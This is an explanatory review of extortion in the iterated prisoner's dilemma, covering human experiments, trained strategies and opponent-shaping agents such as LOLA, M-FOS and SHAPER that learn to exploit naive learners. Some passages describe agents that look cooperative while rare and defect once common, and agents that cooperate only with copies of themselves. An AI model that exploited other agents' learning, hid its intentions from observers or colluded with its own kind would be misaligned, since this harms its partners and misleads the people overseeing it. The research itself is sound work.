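People can look ahead, but they can also resent an unfair deal or hope to improve it. In a 2014 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. They didn't know their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents, mutual defection 10 cents, a lone defector 50 cents and a lone cooperator nothing. Two programs extorted, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two enforced generous links with the same two slopes. Against all four, a student would have earned the most by always cooperating.

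The extorting programs earned more than their opponents, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. They averaged 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, while the generous programs averaged 23.7 and 23.5. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation rose from 53% to 76% with the generous programs and from 30% to 40% with the extorting ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. A third of the students who faced extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

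A student who cooperated 10% less with the factor-3 program lost 1.1 cents a round but cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues see the reduced cooperation as punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. The researchers also considered whether students needed more time to learn, but pointed out that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

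Habit is another possible explanation. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who copies the program's last move will cooperate more with a generous program, which opens with cooperation, than with an extorting one, which opens with defection and often fails to reciprocate. *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (2015) raises the possibility that simple learning from reward could produce the same wide range of behaviour without any desire to punish.

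Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, varied the two conditions that might have held extortion back. Their 256 students played at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, and half of them knew their opponent was a computer program. Each student played against either the factor-3 extortioner from the 2014 experiment or its generous counterpart, with 32 students in each of the eight groups. The table shows which program earned more.

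| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students didn't know it was a program | Generous | Generous |
| Students knew it was a program | No significant difference | Extorting |

In the long games against a known program, the extorting program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds, but an extortioner gets more points from the same amount of cooperation. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Even in these games, the extorting program's overall average was slightly below the 3 points a round that constant mutual cooperation would have paid. It exceeded 3 only towards the end, averaging 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

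The two experiments had similar results in short games against an unidentified opponent, where their conditions overlap. Hilbe and colleagues expected generosity to be more profitable in the long run, but Wang and colleagues found that a long game favours extortion if people know they are playing a machine. A long game wasn't enough by itself. Students who didn't know they were playing a machine cooperated less and less with the extortioner over the 500 rounds, which is hard to explain if they were merely slow to learn.

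It is less clear why the knowledge made such a difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine. But these students had also been told that the program was fixed, and there is no point in holding out against an opponent that can't give way. The students who didn't know they were playing a program were told only that they had a fixed opponent, which some may have taken to mean the same person throughout. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would also yield to a human they knew was following a fixed strategy.

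In both experiments, the extortioner was a program. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, tested whether people would extort each other. They had 51 pairs of students play 49 rounds with the 2014 payoffs. Fifteen pairs had no bonus for winning. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and in the other 18, either player could.

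Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without the bonus and 35% with it, and their average earnings in the game fell from 23 cents a round to 19. Of the 18 players who could win the bonus while their partners could not, ten won it. Becks and Milinski identified 19 players in the bonus groups whose behaviour resembled extortion. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortion-like players did not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than the partners of the generous-looking players in the control group, but they earned much more when it was included.

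Becks and Milinski say that the behaviour wasn't strictly extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, and they identified likely extortioners partly by whether those players had out-earned their partners. The bonus was also more than an average player in those groups earned from the whole game. The experiment shows fairly clearly that people will keep up an unprofitable demand if something outside the game rewards them for being ahead.

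Unequal power can have a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, more powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only when extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. In other settings, their attempts made cooperation break down.

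### Unbending strategies

Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, instead fixed B's strategy and asked how an extortioner, A, would adjust its factor to raise its own payoff. They call B's strategy unbending if it meets two conditions. First, the players' payoffs must depend only on A's factor, and not on which of the many strategies with that factor A uses. Otherwise A could raise its payoff by switching strategies without changing its factor. Second, A's payoff must fall whenever A raises its factor.

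Generous strategies meet both conditions. Take the mildly generous player from the previous section, whose payoff falls short of 2 by 1.5 times as much as its opponent's does. Its link is B = 1.5A − 1, where A and B are the two payoffs. The extortioner enforces A = χB. Both equations have to hold, so

A = χ / (1.5χ − 1).

The extortioner's payoff falls as χ rises. It earns 0.86 when χ is 3 and 1.20 when χ is 1.5, and its payoff approaches 2 as χ approaches 1. By asking for a larger share, A moves both players down B's line. Chen and Fu show that the same is true whenever B's link has a factor above 1 and a baseline above the mutual-defection payoff, so B needn't be fully generous.

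Some unbending strategies don't enforce a payoff link. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, give an example that becomes (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) in the running game. This player always cooperates after mutual cooperation. After cooperating alone, it cooperates again with probability 2/3. After defecting alone, it defects again, and after mutual defection it cooperates with probability 1/4. When it defects after cooperating alone, the two players typically defect on each other for several rounds. A greedier extortioner causes these runs of mutual defection more often, and it loses more from them than it gains by cooperating less.

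The next table gives the extortioner's payoff against three fixed opponents.

| Extortion factor | Always cooperate | Mildly generous | (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.58 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 2.18 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An extortioner earns more from an unconditional cooperator by raising its extortion factor. Against the two unbending players, it raises its payoff by lowering the factor, until it is practically playing tit-for-tat and both sides earn 2. No strategy, whether or not it links payoffs, earns more than 2 against either of these opponents in the running game.

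Win-stay, lose-shift, which did well in large populations, is not unbending here. Raising the extortion factor from 3 to 10 against it increases the extortioner's payoff from 0.92 to 1.07. It becomes unbending only in games where taking turns to defect pays less than mutual defection. In one of Chen and Fu's examples, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, lone defection 2 and lone cooperation −3. An extortioner with factor 2 then averages −0.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.23. The payoff link still holds, so the extortioner loses about twice as much as its opponent.

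An adapting player may not begin as an extortioner. In the steering paper, Chen and Fu let A use any pair of probabilities for cooperating after B's cooperation and after B's defection. Against the unbending payoff links, A learns to return cooperation every time, wherever it starts. Against (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4), small improvements lead A to always defect if it starts out never cooperating after a defection and returning cooperation less than 20% of the time. A then earns 1.29, well short of 2, and B loses 0.43 a round. Extortioners avoid this outcome because they return cooperation more than a third of the time. B can also prevent it by cooperating after mutual defection with a probability of at most 1/6.

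A strategy can be unbending without being designed to be. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, give the example of (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which came from a computer search for high-scoring memory-one strategies in the game with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. In their simulations of 100 players choosing among a few named strategies, selection favoured this strategy and a generous one, and extortion almost vanished when selection was strong.

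### Who can afford to hold out

An obvious objection is that resisting lowers B's own payoff. Against an extortioner that stays at factor 3, full cooperation would earn B 0.80 a round, whereas (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) earns 0.45 and the mildly generous strategy earns 0.29. B therefore gives up 0.35 or 0.51 a round by resisting. A loses exactly three times as much because of its own payoff link, but that doesn't help B if B cares only about its own payoff.

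Resisting can earn B more than surrendering if A adapts. Suppose B uses (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) and A switches from factor 3 to an equal split partway through a long game. Compared with surrendering from the start, B earns 0.35 less a round before the switch and 1.20 more a round after it. B earns more overall if A switches within about the first 78% of the game. If A instead lowers its factor gradually, B benefits before the split becomes equal, since it already earns 1.04 a round at factor 1.5.

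If A never adapts, B only loses by resisting, so resisting makes sense only if A will respond. A will give way only if it expects B to keep resisting. B therefore has the same credibility problem as someone making a threat. A naive learner can't solve it, because it adjusts to A's current strategy, and every adjustment that raises its payoff brings it closer to giving in. An agent whose developer has fixed its policy after training doesn't have this problem. If that policy is to resist, the agent will keep resisting for as long as it runs.

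In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu also let both players adapt and varied their relative speeds. A learns to be fair when B hardly changes, while B gives in when A hardly changes, as Press and Dyson's learners did. This resembles the Red King effect that Hilbe and colleagues found between hosts and symbionts, in which the slower side gets the larger share. Between these extremes, Chen and Fu describe an arms race. They report that B can enforce fairness even if it learns quickly, as long as it stays somewhat unbending.

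The result depends heavily on that condition. In one version of the model, B starts from a strategy like (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) and can change only the second and fourth probabilities. If the second reaches 1, B has in effect surrendered, because it keeps cooperating however often A exploits it. The model shows that B can adapt somewhat without surrendering, but it doesn't show that a learner free to change all four probabilities would stop before that point.

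Chen and Fu acknowledge that a player may not recognise extortion early enough to resist it, and that people who do recognise it often give up. Another difficulty is that A may want something other than a high payoff in the game. The extortioners in Becks and Milinski's experiment lost money in the game when their partners defected, but the €10 bonus more than made up for the loss, so they had no reason to give way.

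## From 2017: strategies with longer memory

The extortioners in the previous sections use the same four probabilities against everyone, so they also extort each other. A player with a longer memory could work out what kind of opponent it faces and extort only when that raises its payoff. A theorem from 2012 shows that longer memory brings no benefit against one opponent at a time, which does not rule out a benefit across several different opponents.

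### What a longer memory can't change

Press and Dyson proved that a long memory gives a player, B, no advantage against an opponent, A, who remembers only the last round. B cooperates in some fraction of the rounds that follow each of the four possible outcomes, such as mutual cooperation. These four fractions define a memory-one strategy, and B could switch to it without changing either player's long-run payoff. This is because A's next move depends only on the last outcome, so A cannot distinguish the effect of older events on B's moves from chance.

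For example, suppose B repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once against the extortioner with factor 3 in the running game. B cooperates in two-thirds of rounds, so A earns 1.6 and B earns 0.53. B always defects after mutual cooperation, cooperates five times in seven after a round in which only A defected, and always cooperates after its own defections. A memory-one player with the strategy (0, 5/7, 1, 1) would get exactly the same payoffs.

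The theorem also protects cooperative players. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study strategies that never defect first and make full cooperation the opponent's best reply. They find that these strategies can sustain cooperation even against an opponent with a longer memory.

But the four frequencies depend on whom B is playing. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player, B follows the same cycle but cooperates after half the rounds of mutual cooperation rather than none. To match a long-memory player across a whole population, a memory-one player might therefore need a different strategy for each kind of opponent, and it has no way of telling them apart. The theorem also doesn't reduce a match between two long-memory players to memory-one play, and Adami and Hintze pointed out that this is the match that matters once a strategy becomes common.

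### Training for a high score

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used search algorithms to design strategies with longer memories. They trained these strategies to earn a high average payoff against more than 170 opponents, many from the scientific literature.

Most of the training used an evolutionary algorithm. By default, it ran for 500 generations, each time testing 40 candidates against every opponent, keeping the best ten, and replacing the rest with mutated and recombined versions. For strategies made of probabilities, the researchers used a particle swarm, in which many candidate settings move through the space of possibilities, drawn towards the best found so far. After training, a strategy still responds to the history of a match, but its rule no longer changes.

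Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match and payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, and repeated it 50,000 times. The table shows the median score per round of the best strategy of each type.

| Type | How it chooses a move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A fixed move for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two | 2.956 |
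| Hidden Markov model | Random changes between internal states, each with its own chance of cooperating | 2.954 |
| Finite-state machine | Fixed changes between 16 internal states, depending on the opponent's last move | 2.953 |
| Probabilistic lookup table | As for the lookup table, but with probabilities of cooperating | 2.940 |
| Neural network | A small network fed with 17 facts about the match so far | 2.912 |
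| Memory-one | Four probabilities | 2.901 |

Trained strategies took the first eleven places. The best of them never defected first, cooperated fully with each other and quickly retaliated against defectors, but they won few matches. The lookup table outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents. An extortioner with factor 4 outscored about 151 but finished well below the lookup table on points.

The trained memory-one strategy is (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which Chen and Fu later found to be unbending. It scored only about 0.05 points per round less than the lookup table, so longer memory helped, but most of the advantage over hand-designed strategies came from training.

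Training for a high score did not produce exploitative payoff-linking strategies. Harper and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because several of the training opponents retaliate harshly. They also suggest that training a strategy to maximise its lead over the opponent might produce something closer to extortion, but they didn't try it.

### Measuring extortion from a record of play

A strategy with a longer memory doesn't have four fixed probabilities to check for a payoff link. Knight and colleagues therefore record how often it cooperates after each of the four outcomes in a particular match, then find the extortion-type link that best fits those rates.

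They give a 20-round record of an extortioner with factor 2, whose true strategy is (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), against an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting. As in the proof of the payoff link, the quantity to explain is the change in the player's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. Under an extortionate link, this change must equal α times the player's gain over mutual defection plus β times the opponent's.

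| Previous round | Player cooperated next | Gains (player, opponent) | Observed change | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 of 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1 of 5 | −1, 4 | −0.8 | −0.70 |
| Only the player defected | 3 of 8 | 4, −1 | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| Both defected | 0 of 4 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method finds the α and β that minimise the sum of the squared errors, which here are α = 0.08 and β = −0.155. The estimated extortion factor is −β/α, or 1.94, which is close to the true value of 2.

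The squared errors add up to 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.1², or about 0.04, so the observed behaviour is about 0.21 from the nearest extortion strategy. Hilbe and colleagues counted a strategy as extortionate only if it was within 0.1, so this extortioner would fail their test after 20 rounds. With much longer records, Knight and colleagues estimated the factor at 1.998, with almost no error.

To be identified as an extortioner, a player must have an estimated factor above 1 as well as a small error. A player who always defects has an error of only 0.06, but its estimated factor is −2.9. When some outcomes never occur, Knight and colleagues fill the gaps with the player's overall rate of cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate with each other would therefore both look like unconditional cooperators, although either would retaliate if the other defected. The method describes how a player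 behaved in one match, which may not show how it would behave in another.

### Extorting the weak and cooperating with the strong

Knight and colleagues applied this measure to their tournament of 204 strategies. The extortioner with factor 2, which came 200th, had an average error of 0.02 because it behaved in nearly the same way towards everyone. The winner, the lookup table that Harper and colleagues had trained, had an average error of 1.06, close to the 1.24 of an unconditional cooperator, but it fitted a link much better in some matches. In individual matches, the top scorers behaved extortionately towards a number of weaker strategies but not towards each other. Against the weakest scorers, they often ended up in mutual defection.

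In a 2019 preprint of the study, Knight and colleagues wrote that no memory-one strategy can be selective in this way. That is true of exact extortion, since a memory-one player who enforces an extortionate link enforces it against everyone. But a memory-one player can exploit some opponents and cooperate with others. After a mistake, for example, win-stay, lose-shift can exploit an unconditional cooperator but goes back to cooperating with a copy of itself.

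Knight and colleagues also used the tournament payoffs in a replicator equation, starting with equal shares of each strategy. They excluded strategies that knew how long a match would last. Only 39 strategies ended with more than 1% of the population. The two most common were the lookup table and the hidden Markov model, the tournament's top two scorers. Strategies tended to survive if they were far from extortion in most matches and close to it in a few.

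This pattern is limited evidence for selective extortion, because tit-for-tat shows it too. Tit-for-tat enforces a link with factor 1, so it never outscores an opponent. The better evidence is that the lookup table outscored 23% of its opponents and behaved extortionately towards some of them. The study doesn't show how much of the lookup table's success came from extorting weak strategies rather than cooperating with strong ones. Cooperation probably matters more in the end, because there is less to gain from extortion as weak strategies die out.

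Extortion is also not always the best way to exploit a weak opponent. A constant defector earns more against an unconditional cooperator than an extortioner does. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) find that a player's best memory-one reply is often not extortionate. Extortion is more useful against opponents who would stop cooperating if they got nothing in return.

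### Recognising one's own kind

Adami and Hintze's tagged equalizers were an earlier kind of selective player. They cooperated with each other and enforced a payoff link on everyone else. The same idea works for extortioners. Suppose that extortioners with factor 3 recognise and cooperate with each other in the running game. The table shows what happens when they enter a large population of another type.

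| Residents | Payoffs when they meet (extortioner, resident) | Residents among themselves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0, 0 | 0 | Extortioners spread once there are two |
| Always cooperate | 2.4, 0.8 | 2 | Extortioners spread from the start |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.92, 0.31 | 2 | Extortioners spread only above 39% |

When extortioners can recognise each other, they earn 2 instead of 0 against each other, which removes the main reason that selection disfavours them in large populations. They still can't invade win-stay, lose-shift players when rare, because they extort opponents with whom they could have earned 2.

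A more selective player would also cooperate with win-stay, lose-shift players. It would earn 2 from everyone in that population, as the residents do, so selection would not remove it. If unconditional cooperators appeared, it could earn 2.4 from each. Selection can therefore disfavour unconditional extortion while a strategy that sometimes extorts survives.

Players can recognise each other by their moves, without a visible tag. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) designed an "information player" that spends its first ten rounds with each new opponent choosing the moves that reveal the most about that opponent's strategy. Another information player can predict these moves, so the two soon recognise each other, even if 5% of moves are mistakes, and then cooperate. Against everyone else, information players choose whichever memory-one strategy gives their own kind the largest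 lead.

Lee and colleagues tested it in populations of 100, using the running game's payoffs. A single information player took over a population of extortioners 51 times as often as a neutral mutant would. That result mostly reflects the extortioners' weakness, since an unconditional cooperator did slightly better. More impressively, the information player was also more likely than a neutral mutant to take over populations of every other memory-one strategy tested, including a robust generous one, and none of them ever took over a population of information players.

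Information players often cooperate with other types while rare and defect against them once common. Someone who observed such an agent only while it was rare could therefore mistake it for a cooperative one.

Recognition can also evolve without anyone designing it. Knight, Harper and colleagues (*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, 2018) studied contests between every pair of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14. They trained three finite-state machines to take over populations, and two of these developed a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that identifies their own kind. One cooperates twice, defects, and then goes on to cooperate if its opponent opened the same way.

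Strategies with handshakes resisted invasion best, while those trained for a high total payoff invaded best. Payoff-linking strategies did both poorly in populations of more than two. A developer who selects agents for how well they spread may therefore get agents that cooperate only with copies of themselves, while selecting for payoff may produce agents that cooperate more broadly.

Recognising an opponent takes time, and a player's payoff can suffer in the rounds spent on it. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that a longer memory helps less when a game is likely to end soon, because there is too little history to use. A visible tag makes those rounds unnecessary, but opponents can imitate it, just as they can copy a handshake if they know the sequence.

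### How much depends on the opponents

Selective strategies need some opponents they can exploit and others worth cooperating with, so their success depends on who else is playing. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code for the 63 strategies and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of those runs, but none of the 50,000 runs of Harper and colleagues' tournament, which had 176 strategies.

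The 2025 study then added the entrants from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament to Axelrod's, and a generous payoff-linking strategy came first. In a larger field of 272 strategies, the trained lookup table came first again, and the best of Axelrod's original entrants came 16th. The leading strategies in that field cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker ones. There was less to gain from treating opponents differently in Axelrod's original field, because its entrants cooperated in about 75% of rounds and many were designed to do well with strategies like tit-for-tat.

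The training objective and the opponents used in training also matter. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, used Q-learning to train agents to raise both their own payoffs and their lead over opponents. The agents learned a forgiving strategy with a two-round memory, although the second aim might be expected to encourage extortion. The strategy usually copies the opponent's last move but cooperates again after two rounds of mutual defection. In simulations with 15 other strategies, including eight that enforce payoff links, it eventually took over the population.

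That doesn't show what would happen if an agent were trained only to stay ahead. Su and colleagues' training opponents also included well-known fixed strategies, some of which forgive at most one defection. An agent that tries to exploit such opponents soon loses their cooperation, but one trained against patient, naive learners might find that extortion raises its payoff.

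## From 2018: agents trained to shape another agent's learning

In 2017, Harper and colleagues trained strategies that learned to exploit some weak opponents, but those opponents followed fixed rules. In work published from 2018 on, researchers trained agents against opponents that were also learning. Some of these agents learned to extort their opponents without being given the strategy.

### Why two naive learners end up defecting

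Suppose players A and B in the running game are both naive learners, and each starts out cooperating half the time, whatever the other does. Cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 and doesn't affect B's next move. The same is true for B, so both learn to cooperate less.

More generally, suppose each player responds only to the other's last move. B's responsiveness is its probability of cooperating after A cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after A defects. Cooperating directly lowers A's payoff by 1, but B's response raises it by 3 times B's responsiveness. If A is a patient learner, it therefore moves towards cooperation only if B's responsiveness is above 1/3. If B's two probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that its responsiveness is that high is only 2 in 9.

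Once both players have drifted into defection, they have trouble learning to cooperate. When B almost never cooperates, A's response to B's cooperation hardly affects A's payoff, so A has little reason to change that response.

A would benefit from being more responsive if this taught B to cooperate. But a naive learner evaluates each change to its policy as if B's policy were fixed, so it doesn't count that benefit.

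### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, put the missing benefit into the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, appeared at a conference in 2018. Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters of the two policies, and V_A and V_B the players' expected payoffs. A naive learner tries to raise V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA agent tries to raise

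V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), where Δθ_B = η ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B).

Here ∇_B V_B is the direction in which small changes to B's parameters raise B's payoff fastest, and η is B's learning rate. So Δθ_B is the step that B would take next as a naive learner, and A evaluates its own policy as if B had already taken it. Because Δθ_B depends on θ_A, A can influence the step. For small steps, A changes its parameters in proportion to

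∇_A V_A + η (∇_B V_A)ᵀ (∇_A ∇_B V_B).

A simplified version of the running game shows what each term does. Suppose B cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, and A returns B's cooperation with probability p and otherwise defects. Then V_A = (3 − p)y and V_B = (3p − 1)y. The last column of the table uses p = y = 0.5 and η = 0.1.

| Term | Meaning | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇_A V_A | Direct effect on A of raising p | −y | −0.5 |
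| η | B's learning rate | η | 0.1 |
| ∇_B V_A | A's gain if B cooperates more | 3 − p | 2.5 |
| ∇_A ∇_B V_B | Effect of raising p on B's incentive to cooperate | 3 | 3 |

A naive learner uses only the first term, so it lowers p. For a LOLA agent, the total is −0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.25, so it raises p. But if B cooperates in 90% of rounds, the first term is −0.9 and the total is −0.15, so the LOLA agent lowers p too. In this example, the LOLA agent returns cooperation while B still has a lot to learn, and begins to take advantage of B once B cooperates most of the time.

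### LOLA's results and its assumptions

Foerster and colleagues used a donation game with benefit 2 and cost 1, and subtracted 2 from every payoff. The figures below add the 2 back, so mutual defection gives each agent 0 and mutual cooperation gives each agent 1. Each agent had a memory-one strategy with an adjustable opening move, and the discount factor was 0.96.

Across 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94. The LOLA agents behaved like tit-for-tat players 81% of the time. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged 0.83.

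In a further test, a LOLA agent outscored a naive learner by 0.72 to 0.46, though the naive learner did much better than it would have against another naive learner. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which anticipates a LOLA update instead of a naive one. It earned less against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did (0.83 versus 0.96). They warned that a more global search might still find ways to exploit LOLA.

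To calculate the LOLA update, A needs B's parameters, payoffs, learning rule and learning rate. A can estimate the parameters from B's behaviour, but this is less reliable. In a coin game played on a grid, where taking the other player's coins amounts to defection, LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

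LOLA also treats B as a naive learner, which is wrong whenever B uses LOLA too. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) presents a game in which two LOLA agents each push ahead, expecting the other to adjust, and both end up worse off. A starker example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each lose 100 if they crash. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in this game in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022).

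LOLA also had trouble with neural networks. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, took two networks that played identically but had different weights, and found that they played very differently after a single LOLA update. LOLA agents with neural-network policies often ended up defecting in the game where simpler LOLA agents had learned tit-for-tat.

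Later methods repaired these faults one at a time:

- Letcher and colleagues' version reduces the shaping term when it conflicts with a more stable update. It learned tit-for-tat as well as LOLA did.
- *COLA* (2022) looks for a pair of updates that are consistent with each other, so neither agent has to mistake the other for a naive learner.
- Zhao and colleagues penalise changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters, which makes the result depend much less on how a network encodes its policy.
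- *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) rewrites LOLA's shaping term using estimates of how good each action is for each player. An agent whose dealings with B have gone well then favours actions that are good for B.

### M-FOS: learning in the outer game

Lu and colleagues dropped the look-ahead formula altogether. Their method, M-FOS, trains an agent in an outer game in which a single step is a whole repeated prisoner's dilemma. The outer game proceeds as follows:

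1. A's outer policy, a neural network, reads the strategies that both players used in the last episode and chooses A's next memory-one strategy.
2. The two strategies play an episode, and A's payoff from it is A's reward for this step.
3. B updates its strategy with its own learning rule.
4. After 100 such steps, training adjusts the outer policy to raise A's total reward.

In the outer game, B's learning is part of how the environment changes. A therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can use standard methods to search for a good outer policy without knowing B's learning rule or differentiating through it. Lu and colleagues tried PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, and reported the better result. The payoffs below are on the same scale as LOLA's.

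| M-FOS plays against | M-FOS earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| A naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| A LOLA agent | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the same tests, LOLA earned only 0.70 against the naive learner. LOLA looks one update ahead, while M-FOS trains on the consequences of 100 updates.

M-FOS exploited LOLA when it was trained with the genetic algorithm. When it was trained with PPO, M-FOS earned 0.97 and LOLA 0.98, close to full cooperation. So Foerster and colleagues were right to worry about global search, but not every training method led to exploitation of LOLA.

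Two M-FOS agents mostly ended up playing tit-for-tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with M-FOS agents. Work from 2024 explains why this order helps.

### Worse than extortion

Lu and colleagues describe M-FOS as the first learning algorithm to discover Press and Dyson's extortion strategies. M-FOS was harsher than that against the naive learner, pushing the learner's payoff down to −0.14, whereas a fixed extortioner can't push its opponent below 0 in a donation game. A fixed extortioner would need an extortion factor of roughly 50 or more to match M-FOS's own payoff of 1.49.

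M-FOS first played something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection. This exploited the learner's delay in adapting. A naive learner changes only a little after each episode, so it keeps cooperating for a while after cooperation has stopped benefiting it.

The running game shows why this is profitable. Suppose B cooperates throughout, while A extorts with factor 3 in half the episodes and always defects in the rest. A earns 2.4 in the first kind of episode and 3 in the second, for an average of 2.7. B earns 0.8 and −1, for an average of −0.1. A fixed extortioner can earn at most 2.67 in this game. But B would gradually learn to defect, so A has to return to extortion often enough to get B to cooperate again.

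To remove the delay, Lu and colleagues showed the opponent A's next strategy in advance and let it take a thousand learning steps before replying. M-FOS then settled on a strategy whose possible payoffs lay close to a straight line tilted in its own favour, and it earned 1.29. A fixed extortioner with factor 3 earns the same from an unconditional cooperator in this game. This result is the best evidence that M-FOS found a payoff link, and it suggests that training leads to something like classic extortion when the opponent adapts fully and to harsher exploitation when the opponent lags.

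A later comparison fits this explanation. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) trained three kinds of agent against naive learners in a finite version of the same game. One used the method from *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), which trains a policy over a learner's whole development but then keeps it fixed while the learner adapts. Another used SHAPER, the 2023 paper's own method, which merges the two levels of M-FOS into a single network that retains information from earlier episodes.

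| Method | Agent earns | Naive learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| M-FOS | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| The Good Shepherd | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Naive learner | 0 | 0 |

Khan and colleagues call all three trained policies extortion-like, but only the fixed policy left the learner better off than mutual defection would have. A fixed policy has to keep cooperation worthwhile for the learner indefinitely, whereas an agent with memory can get the learner to cooperate and then stop rewarding cooperation. The payoffs to SHAPER and the learner are close to the 2 and −1 that a constant defector and a constant cooperator would get.

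### Training that needs less information

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS still read B's strategy directly, although in a coin game it saw only the play. In 2024, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* identified a flaw in M-FOS's training method. Learners usually update on a batch of many games, so a single action by A has only a small effect on B's update, but that effect carries over into every later game. M-FOS gave too much weight to the current episode relative to these later games.

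The corrected method in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* needs neither B's parameters nor B's learning rule. Agents trained with it rarely defected at first but exploited the learner towards the end. M-FOS agents with the same kind of network defected from the start and earned less. In the 2024 study's simpler version with exact payoffs, the shaping agent still learned to extort when it started from pure defection.

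In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues used training to find the update rule itself. Their rule takes A's payoff table and the record of play as input, and changes A's strategy after each match. Training requires information about the opponents, but the finished agent never sees B's policy, payoffs or learning rule. An agent therefore no longer needs privileged access to an opponent to shape it, at least in small games.

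### When reward training leads to extortion

M-FOS's only objective was to maximise its own payoff, whereas McAvoy and colleagues' enforcers aimed for a payoff link that somebody had chosen for them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that M-FOS started with no information about extortion and that the researchers were surprised when the strategy emerged. Reward training produces such behaviour only under certain conditions.

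Shaping B benefits A only if B keeps learning and A keeps meeting it. In the LOLA example, the shaping term is proportional to B's learning rate, so it is zero if B doesn't learn. A also gains nothing from teaching B to cooperate if only B's later partners will benefit. Khan and colleagues tested what happens when learning stops partway by freezing the naive learner after two episodes. SHAPER then switched from extortion to defection, whether or not the frozen policy was cooperative, because extortion was worthwhile only while the learner could still change.

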